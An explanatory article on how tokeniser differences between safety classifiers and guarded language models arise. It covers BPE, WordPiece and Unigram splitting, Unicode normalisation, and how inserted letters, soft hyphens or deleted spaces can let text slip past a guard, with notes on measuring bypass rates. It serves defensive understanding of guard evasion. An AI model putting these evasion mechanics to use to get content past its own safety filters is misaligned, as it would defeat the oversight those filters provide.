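# Tokenisation mismatches between safety classifiers and language models

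## What safety classifiers do and how models read text as tokens

A safety classifier, or guard, is a model that judges whether text is harmful or an attack, and blocks or passes it. Developers put guards in front of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. The language model that receives the text a guard passes is called the guarded model. Before either model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The guard and the guarded model often have different tokenisers, and a tokenisation mismatch occurs when these cut the same text at different places. Mismatches matter for safety because a small change to a text can disrupt the guard's tokens so much that the guard misses content the guarded model still understands. Researchers disagree about how far such misses result from the tokeniser and how far they result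 from the guard's training and small size.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmful content

Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the model card (a developer's public description of a model) for one of the company's guards, defines a jailbreak as a malicious instruction that aims to override a model's built-in safety features. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in untrusted text that the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows them although neither its developer nor its user intended it to. A harmless example is a gardening page with a line telling any assistant that summarises it to end with a soup recipe. Usage varies, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) counts any explicit attempt to override a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as a jailbreak.

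Detecting attacks and detecting harmful content are separate tasks. Llama Prompt Guard 2 detects only attacks. It labels a text malicious if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or the attack is likely to work. Content guards handle harmful questions asked in plain words. Llama Guard 4, for example, sorts text into 14 hazard categories, while Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes ShieldGemma as covering four. Qwen3Guard does some of both tasks, with eight categories of content and a ninth for jailbreaks. It also has a "controversial" label, between safe and unsafe, for cases on which policies differ. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy written by the developer rather than relying on a fixed list of categories.

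### One message through the system

Suppose a user types "Suggest a walk by the river". The application holds the message as a string of characters and sends it to the guard first. If the guard is Llama Guard 4, the application inserts the message into a longer prompt. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* sets out the layout of this prompt, which contains the task, the list of hazard categories, the conversation between two marker lines, and a request for a verdict on the last message only. Llama Guard 4 is a language model and replies in text, with either "safe" or "unsafe" and the category codes. ShieldGemma replies to a similar prompt with "Yes" or "No". Llama Prompt Guard 2 returns a label and a score instead of text, and the application can set the score at which it blocks a message.

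After the guard passes the river message, the application sends the original string to the guarded model, usually without the guard's tokens. The guarded model's own tokeniser starts again from the characters. The system has then tokenised the same message twice, and no component compares the two results.

The guarded model then writes its answer, token by token, and a guard can check that as well. Llama Guard 4 needs the user's message as context for this check. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, an input filter catches unsafe content before the guarded model responds, whereas an output filter lets the model try to answer an unsafe request safely and censors the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. Meta recommends using both filters for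 additional security. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that checks the answer while the guarded model is writing it, so an application can stop a harmful answer partway.

A guard may have to judge text that does not come from a user, such as retrieved passages and the results of software tools (Kanwat, 2026, *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*). An agent is a system in which the model takes actions as well as writing text. If the guard clears text that describes an action, the agent may then carry out that action without further review.

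### From characters to token IDs

A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens, each with a number called the token ID. *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025), a security engineer's essay on Llama Prompt Guard 2, gives an example from GPT-4's vocabulary, where "sincerity" with a space in front of it has the ID 100226. A word without its own entry, such as "humanized", is split into several tokens.

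The ID is an address. It picks out one row in a large table of numbers, and the model computes with that row. In the smallest model of the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), a family of open models from Google, the vocabulary has 256,128 entries and each row holds 2,304 numbers, so the table takes up

256,128 × 2,304 = 590,118,912 parameters,

a little over a fifth of the whole model. By this point the spelling has gone. The model receives a row for "sincerity" and no letters, and whatever it knows about how that row relates to the rows for "sin", "cer" and "ity" it has had to learn from examples. People see at once that a word with a hyphen dropped into it is the same word. For a model it may be an unfamiliar sequence of rows.

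A tokeniser converts characters to IDs in stages. The first is normalisation, which may convert letters to lower case, replace variant forms of a character with one standard form, or remove spaces. Developers normalise text very differently. Chester read the configuration file of Llama Prompt Guard 2 and found that its normalisation deletes the spaces between words, so "hi there this is a test" becomes "hitherethisisatest". Gemma 2's tokeniser preserves whitespace.

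Next, the tokeniser splits the text into rough words, usually at spaces and punctuation. In Chester's example, Qwen's tokeniser splits "hello world" into "hello" and " world", where the space marks the start of a new word. Llama Prompt Guard 2's tokeniser can't split on spaces because its text no longer contains any at this step.

The last step cuts each stretch into entries from the vocabulary. The three common algorithms for this, BPE, WordPiece and Unigram, use different rules to choose among the possible cuts. Qwen's tokeniser turns "hello" into the single token 14990. Llama Prompt Guard 2 has to recover the words from an unbroken run of letters. It usually does, but in one sentence that Chester tested, it split "in any" into "ina" and "ny", although nobody had tampered with those words. The guard therefore received two rows of its table that have little to do with "in" or "any". Keeping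 the spaces would have removed the cause of this split.

### Why the guard and the guarded model differ

Developers rarely train a guard from scratch. They usually take an existing model, called the base model, and train it further on labelled examples. This ties them to the base model's tokeniser, because each row in the model's table corresponds to a numbered token. If they changed the numbering, rows would stand for the wrong tokens. They can adjust the text clean-up around the vocabulary, as Meta did when it modified the tokeniser of Llama Prompt Guard 2 to resist inserted spaces and broken-up words, but the vocabulary is hard to replace. A guard's tokeniser is therefore mostly a by-product of its developers' choice of base model.

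Some developers built their safety classifiers from a model related to the one they meant to guard. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning Llama 4 Scout, one of its chat models, and the classifier has the same tokeniser as Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2, and the Qwen Team built Qwen3Guard on Qwen3.

Speed is a reason to choose otherwise. A guard adds a delay to every message, and so developers often turn to small encoders such as BERT or DeBERTa, models that take in a text whole and return a judgement on it instead of composing a reply. Meta based both versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2 on DeBERTa models from Microsoft. It reports 92.4 milliseconds per classification for the larger version and 19.3 for the smaller, on a text of 512 tokens and an A100 processor. The price is a vocabulary from outside the families of the chat models it protects. Chester looked through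 a sample of common open chat models and found that most of them, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 included, use BPE, whereas Llama Prompt Guard 2 uses Unigram. (A common algorithm does not make a common tokeniser, since two BPE tokenisers with different vocabularies will also cut many texts differently.)

A guard from the same family as a language model doesn't necessarily share its tokeniser, and developers also use guards with other models. Meta offers Llama Guard 4 as a drop-in replacement for its older guards in systems that run Llama 3, but doesn't state whether the two generations share a tokeniser. Unlike most guards, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard takes token IDs as input. Qwen says it works best with models that share Qwen3's tokeniser, and that with any other model the developer has to retokenise the text with Qwen3's vocabulary.

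The table below also gives each guard's inspection window, the largest number of tokens it can judge at once. The tokeniser and window listed for ShieldGemma are those of Gemma 2, assuming Google did not change them. Qwen3Guard's figure comes from a setting in Qwen's commands for running the 4B version, and may not be the model's limit. The size listed for gpt-oss-safeguard is that of the version Kanwat tested, and "not checked" means that OpenAI may or may not have published the detail.

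| Guard | Size (parameters) | Tokeniser | Inspection window | Same tokeniser as the models it usually guards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22 million and 86 million, counting the backbone only | DeBERTa's, modified by Meta; Unigram, according to Chester | 512 tokens | No, for most open chat models |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Llama 4's | Not stated on the card | Yes for Llama 4 Scout and Maverick; not stated for Llama 3 |
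| ShieldGemma | 2, 9 and 27 billion | Gemma 2's, about 256,000 entries (inferred from the base model) | 8,192 tokens (inferred from the base model) | Yes for Gemma 2 (inferred); not checked for later Gemma models |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | Qwen3's | 32,768 tokens in Qwen's example commands; limit not checked | Yes for Qwen3; other models may need the text cut again |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

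Of the five guards, only Llama Prompt Guard 2 has a tokeniser clearly different from those of the models it protects. It is also by far the smallest and has the shortest context window. Meta advises developers to split anything over 512 tokens into segments and scan them in parallel. If an altered text gets past Llama Prompt Guard 2 but Llama Guard 4 catches it, it is hard to tell whether the tokeniser is the reason, because Llama Guard 4 is also more than a hundred times larger. All five guards read the text or its tokens, whereas a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity needs no tokeniser of its own.

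### Two ways to count an evasion

A bypass should count only if the guard passes the text and the guarded model understands it well enough to act on it. Chester first found that small spelling changes to a few words made Llama Prompt Guard 2 pass a text it had flagged, and he nearly stopped there. He then reasoned that developers would mostly use such a small guard to protect modest models they run themselves, and that an attacker gains nothing from a text such a model cannot understand.

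Many studies test only the guard and report a conditional bypass rate. The tester runs a set of unaltered harmful texts through the guard, then alters the ones it flagged and runs those again. If the guard flagged F texts at first and misses B of them after the change, the conditional bypass rate is B/F. Kanwat uses this measure, without running a model behind the guard.

It is sensible to set aside harmful texts that the guard misses before they are altered, since they cannot show what the alteration did, but there can be many of them. Of 600 unaltered harmful texts in Kanwat's test, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed 10.7% and the 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma missed 72.0%. A conditional bypass rate of 100% on ShieldGemma would thus describe only 168 texts, and an attacker would not have needed to alter the other 432. Those miss rates depend on the threshold,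 which was a score of 0.5 for these two guards. A stricter threshold would catch more harmful text but also produce more false positives, which are harmless texts that the guard flags. Of the five guards Kanwat tested, Qwen3Guard had the fewest misses but the most false positives, at 27.8% of a harmless set that included texts of a kind guards tend to flag wrongly. ShieldGemma had the fewest false positives, at 2.8%.

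End-to-end success covers both halves: the guard misses the text and the guarded model also does what it asks. The two measures can lie far apart, as some invented numbers show. A tester has 200 harmful texts, and the guard flags 100 of them unaltered. The tester alters those 100 and the guard now misses 90, a conditional bypass rate of 90%. All 90 go on to the guarded model. The alteration has garbled 50 of them so badly that the model answers some other question. It understands the remaining 40, refuses 31 and complies with 9. Out of the 100 texts that the guard had caught, the attack has succeeded end to end on 9, which is 9%. In general, over the same F texts,

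end-to-end success = conditional bypass rate × share of the passed texts with which the guarded model complies,

and here that is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09.

Heavier alteration tends to push the two factors in opposite directions, because changes that scramble the guard's tokens may also scramble the guarded model's. A milder change to the same 100 texts might get only 30 past the guard, but leave all 30 readable and get the model to comply with 15. It would then be more dangerous than the heavier change, despite having a third of the bypass rate. Compliance also depends on the guarded model's own safety training, which the guard does not affect. The end-to-end success rate therefore applies only to a particular pair of models, and a developer who changes the model behind the guard has to measure it again.

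## How three tokenisation algorithms cut a word, and what one added letter changes

Adding an s to the front of the harmless word "lottery" gives "slottery". Its eight letters have seven gaps between them, and each gap can be cut or left alone, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to divide the word. Most of these need pieces that the vocabulary lacks. If the vocabulary allows both "s" + "lottery" and "slot" + "tery", the tokeniser still outputs only one of them, called the canonical tokenisation. BPE, WordPiece and Unigram can produce different canonical tokenisations, so "lottery" may remain a single token under one algorithm and be split under another.

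### BPE: merges in a learned order

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began in the 1990s as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it so that translation systems could handle words missing from their training text. Training starts from single characters. The program counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. It repeats this as many times as the developer chooses and never merges across a word boundary. Frequent words end up as single symbols. Training produces a vocabulary and a list of merges in the order the program learned them. According to *AdaptBPE* (2026), this list should be proper, meaning that a merge may come only after both of its parts exist.

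To cut a new word, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in that order. Suppose training has produced nine merges. The table shows how they apply to both words.

| Merge | "lottery" | "slottery" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | l o t t e r y | s l o t t e r y |
| 1. e + r | l o t t er y | s l o t t er y |
| 2. s + l | no change | sl o t t er y |
| 3. l + o | lo t t er y | no change |
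| 4. t + er | lo t ter y | sl o t ter y |
| 5. lo + t | lot ter y | no change |
| 6. ter + y | lot tery | sl o t tery |
| 7. lot + tery | lottery | no change |
| 8. sl + o | no change | slo t tery |
| 9. slo + t | no change | slot tery |

"Lottery" becomes a single token. In "slottery", the second merge joins the l to the s, so the third merge can't form "lo". Without "lo", "lot" can't form either, and the seventh merge doesn't apply. The last two merges then build "slot", leaving "tery".

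The break depends on the order of two merges. If l + o came second and s + l third, the l would merge with the o before it could merge with the s, and the remaining merges would rebuild the word, giving "s" + "lottery". Under BPE, an added first letter breaks up a word this way only if it merges with the next letter before that letter merges with the ones that follow. The merge order in this example is invented. In ordinary English "lo" is more common than "sl", so a real tokeniser would probably learn l + o first, and "slottery" might keep more of "lottery" intact than it does in the table.

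Under the formal rule in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (2023), BPE applies the highest-priority merge available anywhere in the text. Position matters only if that merge fits in several places, in which case BPE takes the leftmost pair. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2024) cuts "topology" with the merges t + o, g + y, l + o, p + o and lo + gy, in that order. The second merge joins the last two letters while most of the word is still in single characters, and the result is "to", "po" and "logy". The paper states that BPE does not work from left to right, but descriptions of BPE often get this wrong. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025), a study of how added letters affect text classifiers, describes the learned merges as running from left to right.

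This error can lead to wrong predictions about the effect of an added letter. If BPE worked from left to right, a letter added at the front would be considered for merging first, so it should change how everything after it is split. In actual BPE, the letters after it may already have merged with each other before any merge involving the new letter is applied.

### WordPiece: the longest match from the left

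WordPiece, as used in BERT and its relatives, cuts words from left to right. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) points out that "wordpiece" originally referred to a method based on BPE, but people now often use it for BERT's way of cutting words. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe how Google chose the vocabulary for its translation system. Given a target vocabulary size, the training program uses a greedy search, similar to BPE training, to look for the set of pieces that divides the training text into as few pieces as possible. Wu and colleagues found that vocabularies of 8,000 to 32,000 pieces worked well. In their sample sentence about jet makers, most words stay whole but "feud" becomes "fe" + "ud".

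*Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how BERT's tokeniser cuts a word. The tokeniser finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, cuts it off, and repeats the process on the rest. Entries that can only continue a word begin with "##". For example, "Johanson" may become "johan" + "##son".

If a WordPiece vocabulary has just three entries, "lottery", "slot" and "##tery", the longest match for "lottery" is the whole word. For "slottery", the longest match at the start is "slot", and "##tery" covers the rest. This is the same break as in the BPE table, but it happens because "slot" is in the vocabulary, regardless of merge order. If the BPE merges are reordered so that they give "s" + "lottery", the vocabulary still contains "slot" and "tery", so longest-match cutting would still give "slot" + "tery".

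Deleting "slot" would not necessarily help. To split "slottery" into "s" and "lottery", the tokeniser would then need the entries "s" and "##lottery", because "lottery" without the "##" mark matches only at the start of a word. If nothing matches at some point in a word, the tokeniser discards the partial result and replaces the whole word with one "unknown" token. With the three-entry vocabulary, this would happen to "blottery". Real vocabularies also contain single characters, so it mostly affects unusual symbols. Wu and colleagues kept roughly 500 basic characters for Western languages and mapped the others to the unknown token.

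The greedy rule cannot backtrack, so once it has taken "slot", it keeps that token even though this leaves the poor remainder "tery".

### Unigram: the split with the highest total score

*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) proposed an algorithm that compares complete splits of a word. Training runs in the opposite direction from BPE, starting with a large vocabulary of characters and frequent strings and shrinking it. The algorithm estimates a probability for each entry and calculates how much worse the model would fit the training text without it. It then drops the least useful entries (a fifth of the vocabulary at a time, in Kudo's example), but never single characters, and repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the intended size.

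The model treats each token as independent of its neighbours, which is where the name "unigram" comes from. The probability of a split into tokens x₁ to x_M is therefore a product,

P(x₁, …, x_M) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M),

and the tokeniser outputs the split for which this product is largest. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying very small numbers. The logarithm of a probability is negative, and the best split is the one whose total is closest to zero.

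Give "s" a score of −5, "lottery" −11, "slot" −10 and "tery" −13. In natural logarithms, −5 corresponds to about one token in 150 and −11 to about one in 60,000. These are plausible magnitudes for longer pieces. Jacobs and Pinter (2022), in *Lost in Space Marking*, trained Unigram tokenisers on a million sentences from English Wikipedia, and in three groups of word pieces they found mean log-probabilities of −10.7, −11.3 and −12.7. For "slottery" the two candidates are

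- "s" + "lottery": −5 − 11 = −16
- "slot" + "tery": −10 − 13 = −23

The first split scores 7 higher than the second, which makes it about 1,100 times as probable. Splitting the word into its eight letters would score much lower, at −40, because each letter scores −5.

A long text has far too many splits to list, so the tokeniser uses the Viterbi algorithm. This moves through the text and stores, for each position, the best total of any split that ends there. The best total at a new position comes from adding one token's score to a total already stored. In "slottery", position 1 (after the s) has a best total of −5, and position 4 (after "slot") has −10. At position 8, the end of the word, the algorithm compares −5 − 11 with −10 − 13, keeps −16, and traces back the tokens that produced it. (With only these four entries no split ends at the other positions. Single letters would fill them in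 without changing the winner.)

If a guard uses the WordPiece vocabulary above and the model behind it uses a Unigram tokeniser with these scores, both keep "lottery" whole. Adding an s to the front creates a mismatch, because the guard then receives "slot" and "tery" while the model receives "s" and "lottery".

Unigram keeps the word here because of the numbers. In general, with these four entries, it does so only if

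score("s") + score("lottery") > score("slot") + score("tery").

If "s" scored −13 and the other scores stayed the same, "s" + "lottery" would total −24, below the other split's −23, and Unigram would break the word in the same place as the other two algorithms. A score that low is realistic. Although −5 suits the common s at the end of English plurals, many tokenisers have a separate entry for an s that begins a word, and few words begin with s as a separate piece. With "s" at −5, any score below −18 for "lottery" would have the same effect.

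### The front of the word and the end

When the extra letter is added at the end instead, all three algorithms keep "lottery" whole. BPE applies the nine merges to "lotterys" and gets "lottery" + "s", because no merge joins "y" to "s". WordPiece takes "lottery" first, then "##s" if the vocabulary contains that token. With the original scores, Unigram also gives "lottery" + "s", which scores −16.

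WordPiece works through a word from left to right, so a letter added at the end can change the earlier cuts only if some vocabulary entry runs from an earlier piece through to the new letter. A letter added at the front is part of the first match, and every later cut depends on where that match ends. BPE doesn't work in one direction, but *Certified Splitting* (2026) cites a proof that bounds how far text appended on the right can move its cuts.

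The marks that record where words begin or end matter as much as the algorithm. A vocabulary may contain "lottery" only as a piece that starts a word, in which case the tokeniser can't use that entry for "slottery". In Jacobs and Pinter's examples, a tokeniser that marks the start of a word can use the same token for "polynomial" and the stem of "polynomials", because the added s doesn't change how the word starts. A tokeniser that marks word ends can't share that token, but it can reuse "conservative" in "neoconservative". According to their survey, BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 distinguish the beginnings of words, while the first GPT and XLM mark the ends. Sennrich and colleagues' BPE also used an end-of-word symbol. In such a tokeniser, adding a letter to the end of "lottery" means the y no longer carries the mark, while adding one to the front may leave the token usable.

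Gow-Smith, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces*, looked at real words with prefixes. They trained BPE and Unigram tokenisers, each with a vocabulary of 16,000 entries, on a million Wikipedia sentences and compared them with WordPiece. All three mark the start of a word. The cuts below come from the paper's examples, with these marks removed.

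| Word | BPE | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | equal | equal |
| unequal | un, equ, al | un, equ, al | un, e, qual |
| accessible | accessible | access, ible | accessible |
| unaccessible | un, ac, cess, ible | un, acc, ess, ible | un, ac, ces, s, ible |
| saturated | sat, urated | sat, ura, ted | sat, ur, ated |
| unsaturated | uns, atur, ated | uns, at, ura, ted | un, sa, tur, ated |

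In "unsaturated", BPE and WordPiece attach the first letter of "saturated" to the prefix, much as the "s" was joined to the "l" of "lottery". Unigram cuts after "un" in every case but still splits "equal" and "accessible".

Gow-Smith and colleagues also scored the cuts against a dictionary of word structure. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a tokeniser's cuts that fall at true boundaries with the share of true boundaries it finds. On words with prefixes only, Unigram scored 63.6, BPE 40.2 and WordPiece 32.2. On words with suffixes only, Unigram scored 60.5, BPE 49.4 and WordPiece 53.4. WordPiece therefore does far worse on prefixes than on suffixes, while Unigram does slightly better. These are averages for genuine prefixes and one vocabulary size. Scores may differ for a meaningless single letter, since a vocabulary is more likely to have a useful entry for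 "un" than for a stray "s" at the start of a word.

Even a cut in the right place can leave the model with a different token. BERT's tokeniser correctly splits "beatable" into "beat" + "able" and "unbeatable" into "un" + "beat" + "able". But the "beat" that starts a word has the ID 3786 and the "beat" inside a word has the ID 19442, and each has its own row in the model's table. The "lottery" that Unigram preserved in "slottery" may likewise be a different token from the "lottery" that starts a word. Gow-Smith and colleagues found that 8.7% of their BPE vocabulary and 9.1% of their Unigram vocabulary consisted of duplicates that differed only in the word-boundary mark. Most entries had no duplicate, so a word that existed only in its word-initial form had to be split when other letters came before it. The duplication is still a recognised fault in tokenisers. *Explicit Boundary Markers for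 Subword Vocabularies* (2026) proposes to remove it by marking word boundaries separately, so that a whole word has the same form wherever it occurs.

### Why a broken word matters to a classifier

A community centre might use a mail filter that puts messages about the lottery in their own folder. In the filter's training messages, "lottery" was nearly always one token, and the filter learned to associate that token strongly with the lottery folder. "Slot" also appeared, mostly in requests to book the badminton hall, while "tery" hardly appeared at all. When the tokeniser splits "slottery" into "slot" + "tery", the filter doesn't receive the "lottery" token, and "slot" points towards badminton.

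*Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2021) explains the effect by distinguishing two ways a model can arrive at a word's meaning. The model may have stored the meaning, either in the embedding row for a whole-word token or, for a frequent word in several pieces, in its other parameters. Otherwise it has to compute the meaning from the pieces. BERT cuts "mobilize" into the unhelpful pieces "mob", "ili" and "ze", but the word occurs 6,904 times in English Wikipedia, its main training text, so BERT has had the chance to learn what the combination means. "Templatize" doesn't occur there, so BERT has only "te", "mp", "lat" and "ize" to go on. The meaning of a misspelling such as "slottery" also has to be computed from its pieces. Pieces can also mislead a model, as when BERT's cut of "superbizarre" joins the "b" of "bizarre" to "super" and creates an association with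 "superb", although the word is negative.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the cuts themselves make a difference by training BERT to classify single words in three ways: as positive or negative in product reviews, as belonging to physics or computer science, and as typical of entertainment or discussion forums. They compared BERT's usual cuts with cuts between stems and affixes, using the same vocabulary for both. Over 20 training runs, the cuts between stems and affixes raised the average F1 score on the test words from 62.4 to 63.9 for reviews, from 70.0 to 72.3 for science and from 66.4 to 70.1 for forums. On words that occurred more than 500 times, the usual cuts did as well or better, as one would expect if BERT had stored those words' meanings.

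Little else changed in the experiment, so it isolates the effect of the cuts, and that effect is modest. The experiment tested isolated words, whereas a guard usually judges a sentence or more. Models can also learn to handle bad cuts. Sennrich and colleagues noted that their translation models were robust when the tokeniser split words more than necessary. Kudo trained translation models on varying splits of the same sentences and found that this improved their results, especially on text unlike the training data. Without such training, he observed, a model treats two splits of "Hello World" as completely different inputs. A guard trained on many misspellings may have learned that "slot" + "tery" often stands for "lottery".

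Whether an added letter gets a message past the mail filter can depend on the rest of the message. Suppose the filter adds up one weight per token and files a message under "lottery" if the total is 2 or more. "Lottery" has a weight of 4, "ticket" and "draw" 2 each, "slot" −1, and every other token 0. The message "Lottery tonight?" scores 4. If "lottery" becomes "slottery" and is cut into "slot" + "tery", the score falls to −1 and the filter misses the message. "Lottery ticket for the draw" scores 8, and the same change lowers it to 3, so the filter still catches it. Real guards combine tokens in far more complicated ways, but they too can draw on the surrounding words.

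The worked example therefore shows only that one added letter can move token boundaries under all three algorithms, not whether a guard's verdict changes as well. Schulz and colleagues tested this and found that added letters fooled their WordPiece classifiers most often and their Unigram classifiers never. Unigram's rule cannot by itself guarantee that result, because a different score for "s" was enough to make it break up the word.

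## How spaces, padding and text length move token boundaries

Two tokenisers with the same algorithm and vocabulary can still split a message differently if they normalise the text differently first. A safety classifier and the language model it protects may also process different amounts of a message, because a classifier with a small input window processes a long text in parts or processes only the beginning.

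### Three meanings of padding

People use the word "padding" for three different things. One is batch padding, which gives texts the same number of tokens so that a model can process them together as rows of one table. If three messages have 5, 8 and 12 tokens, the program adds seven blank tokens to the first and four to the second, along with a mask that excludes the blanks from the model's calculations. *SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018) describes a widely used tokeniser of the same name, which reserves a vocabulary number for the blank token. The program adds the blanks after the tokeniser has cut the text, so they move no boundaries, and if the mask is correct they should not affect the classifier's verdict.

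Padding can also mean extra characters added to a word, as in "slottery" or "lot-tery". The tokeniser processes these characters as part of the text, so they can change how it splits the word.

Other writers use "padding" to mean extra text around a message, such as three paragraphs about tomatoes before a question about the lottery. The question keeps its spelling and mostly keeps its tokens, but its position in the text changes. The part of the question that a safety classifier with a small window processes at one time may also change.

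### How tokenisers treat spaces

Many older tools cut a sentence at its spaces and then discard them. As Kudo and Richardson point out, this loses information: the tokens "Hello", "world" and "." don't show whether there was a space before the full stop. SentencePiece instead replaces each space with a visible symbol, ▁, and treats it as an ordinary character. "Hello world." might become "Hello", "▁wor", "ld" and ".". To get the text back, a program joins the pieces and turns the symbol into a space again. Kudo and Richardson call this lossless tokenisation and define it as

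Decode(Encode(Normalize(text))) = Normalize(text).

The right-hand side is the normalised text, so the model never receives anything that normalisation removed. A guard that cleans its input changes only its own copy, because the application sends the original string to the guarded model.

Tokenisers differ in how they split runs of spaces. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) describes a tokeniser with single tokens for runs of 2 to 24 spaces, which its developers added by hand in place of the last 23 ordinary entries. This tokeniser can encode a run of 24 spaces as one token, whereas one that represents each space separately needs 24. It also adds a space at the start of every text, so that the first word can have the same token as it would in the middle of a sentence.

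### What normalisation unifies and what it leaves alone

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often allows several ways of writing the same text. The é in "café" can be one character, or an e followed by an accent mark. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms that remove such differences. One of them, NFKC, is the default in SentencePiece. It splits each character as far as Unicode's tables allow, puts the accent marks in a fixed order, and recombines letters and marks wherever a single character exists for them.

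A narrower form, NFC, unifies only characters that should look and behave the same. NFKC, where the K stands for "compatibility", also unifies variants that may look different, such as the full-width letters of East Asian typesetting, the single character "ﬁ", superscripts, and the no-break space that keeps two words on one line. This can change the meaning of text, as when 2⁵ becomes 25. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text.

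NFKC doesn't change text made up only of ASCII characters, a basic set of 128 that includes unaccented English letters, digits, common punctuation and the plain space. It therefore can't remove the s from "slottery", delete an ordinary hyphen or reduce two spaces to one. It also keeps capital letters and accents.

BERT's clean-up, as implemented in *tokenizers 0.22.2*, an open-source library for building tokenisers, deletes control characters and invisible formatting characters, and turns every kind of whitespace into a plain space. By default it also converts text to lower case and removes accents, for example by splitting é into e and an accent mark and deleting the mark. The table shows the results of applying NFKC and BERT's default clean-up to the same texts.

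| Text as typed | After NFKC | After BERT's default clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Lottery | lottery |
| ｌｏｔｔｅｒｙ (full-width letters) | lottery | no change |
| ﬁne (with "ﬁ" as one character) | fine | no change |
| café | café | cafe |
| 2⁵ | 25 | no change |
| "now" and "here" with a no-break space between them | plain space | plain space |
| "lottery" with an invisible soft hyphen after "lot" | no change | lottery |
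| ѕсоре (all Cyrillic letters) | no change | no change |

BERT's clean-up removes the soft hyphen, a character that marks where a word may break at the end of a line, but leaves full-width letters unchanged. NFKC keeps the soft hyphen but converts full-width letters to ordinary ones. If a guard used one clean-up and the model it guards used the other, their tokenisers would receive different characters in six of the eight rows. In two of those six, "Lottery" and "café", only capitals or accents differ.

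Neither clean-up works on the Cyrillic row. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives "scope" as an example of a word that looks the same in Latin and Cyrillic letters, and supplies a separate table of look-alikes. To compare two texts, a program converts each one by separating accents from their letters, dropping most invisible characters, and replacing every remaining character with a representative of its look-alike group. The converted texts are only for comparison. The same table turns the digit 1 into the letter l, so a model that read the converted text would lose some of its numbers.

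### When one model drops a character that the other keeps

Suppose a guard's tokeniser applies only NFKC, while the guarded model's tokeniser deletes invisible characters. If "lottery" contains a soft hyphen, the guard may receive "lot", the hyphen and "tery", which are harder to interpret than the intact word the guarded model receives. Swapping the two clean-up steps would give the guard the intact word and the guarded model the split one.

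Deleting invisible characters everywhere would make the two inputs match, but it would change the meaning of some text. In a Persian example from the Unicode Consortium, a word means "a letter" with an invisible non-joiner in it and "names of" without it. A guard with BERT's clean-up would receive "names of" in both cases. Some emoji also depend on invisible characters. The farmer emoji can consist of a man, a joiner and an ear of rice, and deleting the joiner leaves the man and the rice as separate emoji.

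Tokenisers also differ in how they handle emoji that are missing from their vocabulary. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* describes a tokeniser set to fall back on bytes, the units in which computers store text, so a four-byte birthday cake emoji can become four tokens. WordPiece would replace the emoji with the unknown token. If someone types "party" with the cake directly after it, WordPiece may treat the two as one word and replace both with the unknown token.

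Two models can use the same tokenising program and still receive different characters, because its normalisation settings can vary. SentencePiece offers five normalisation rules: NFKC with extra handling of spaces (the default), plain NFKC, a version of each that also removes case differences, and no normalisation. The normaliser is also optional in Hugging Face's library, which includes BERT's clean-up, according to the library's *Components* guide. Even two tokenisers labelled NFKC may normalise rare text differently, because Kudo and Richardson implemented only a subset of NFKC in SentencePiece, without the full reordering of accent marks.

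### "Now here" and "nowhere"

If a tokeniser deletes spaces before it cuts, "now here" and "nowhere" become the same string. Llama Prompt Guard 2's tokeniser works this way, and the configuration that Chester printed deletes spaces both before and after NFKC. From that point the scores alone decide the split. Suppose a Unigram vocabulary gives "nowhere" a score of −10, "now" −7 and "here" −8:

- "nowhere": −10
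- "now" + "here": −7 − 8 = −15

The single token's log-probability is 5 higher, which makes it about 150 times as probable. The guard receives "nowhere" for both "The bus is now here" and "The bus is nowhere", although the sentences have opposite meanings.

Different scores would not restore the distinction between "now here" and "nowhere", because the tokeniser receives the same string for both and produces one result. If "now" scored −4 and "here" scored −5, the tokeniser would choose the split, with its total of −9, but it would then split the real word "nowhere" as well.

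A tokeniser that keeps the space avoids confusing "now here" with "nowhere". *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022) explains that only vocabulary pieces that match part of the text are candidates for the split. The piece "nowhere" doesn't match any part of "now▁here", where "▁" marks the space, so the tokeniser can't choose it.

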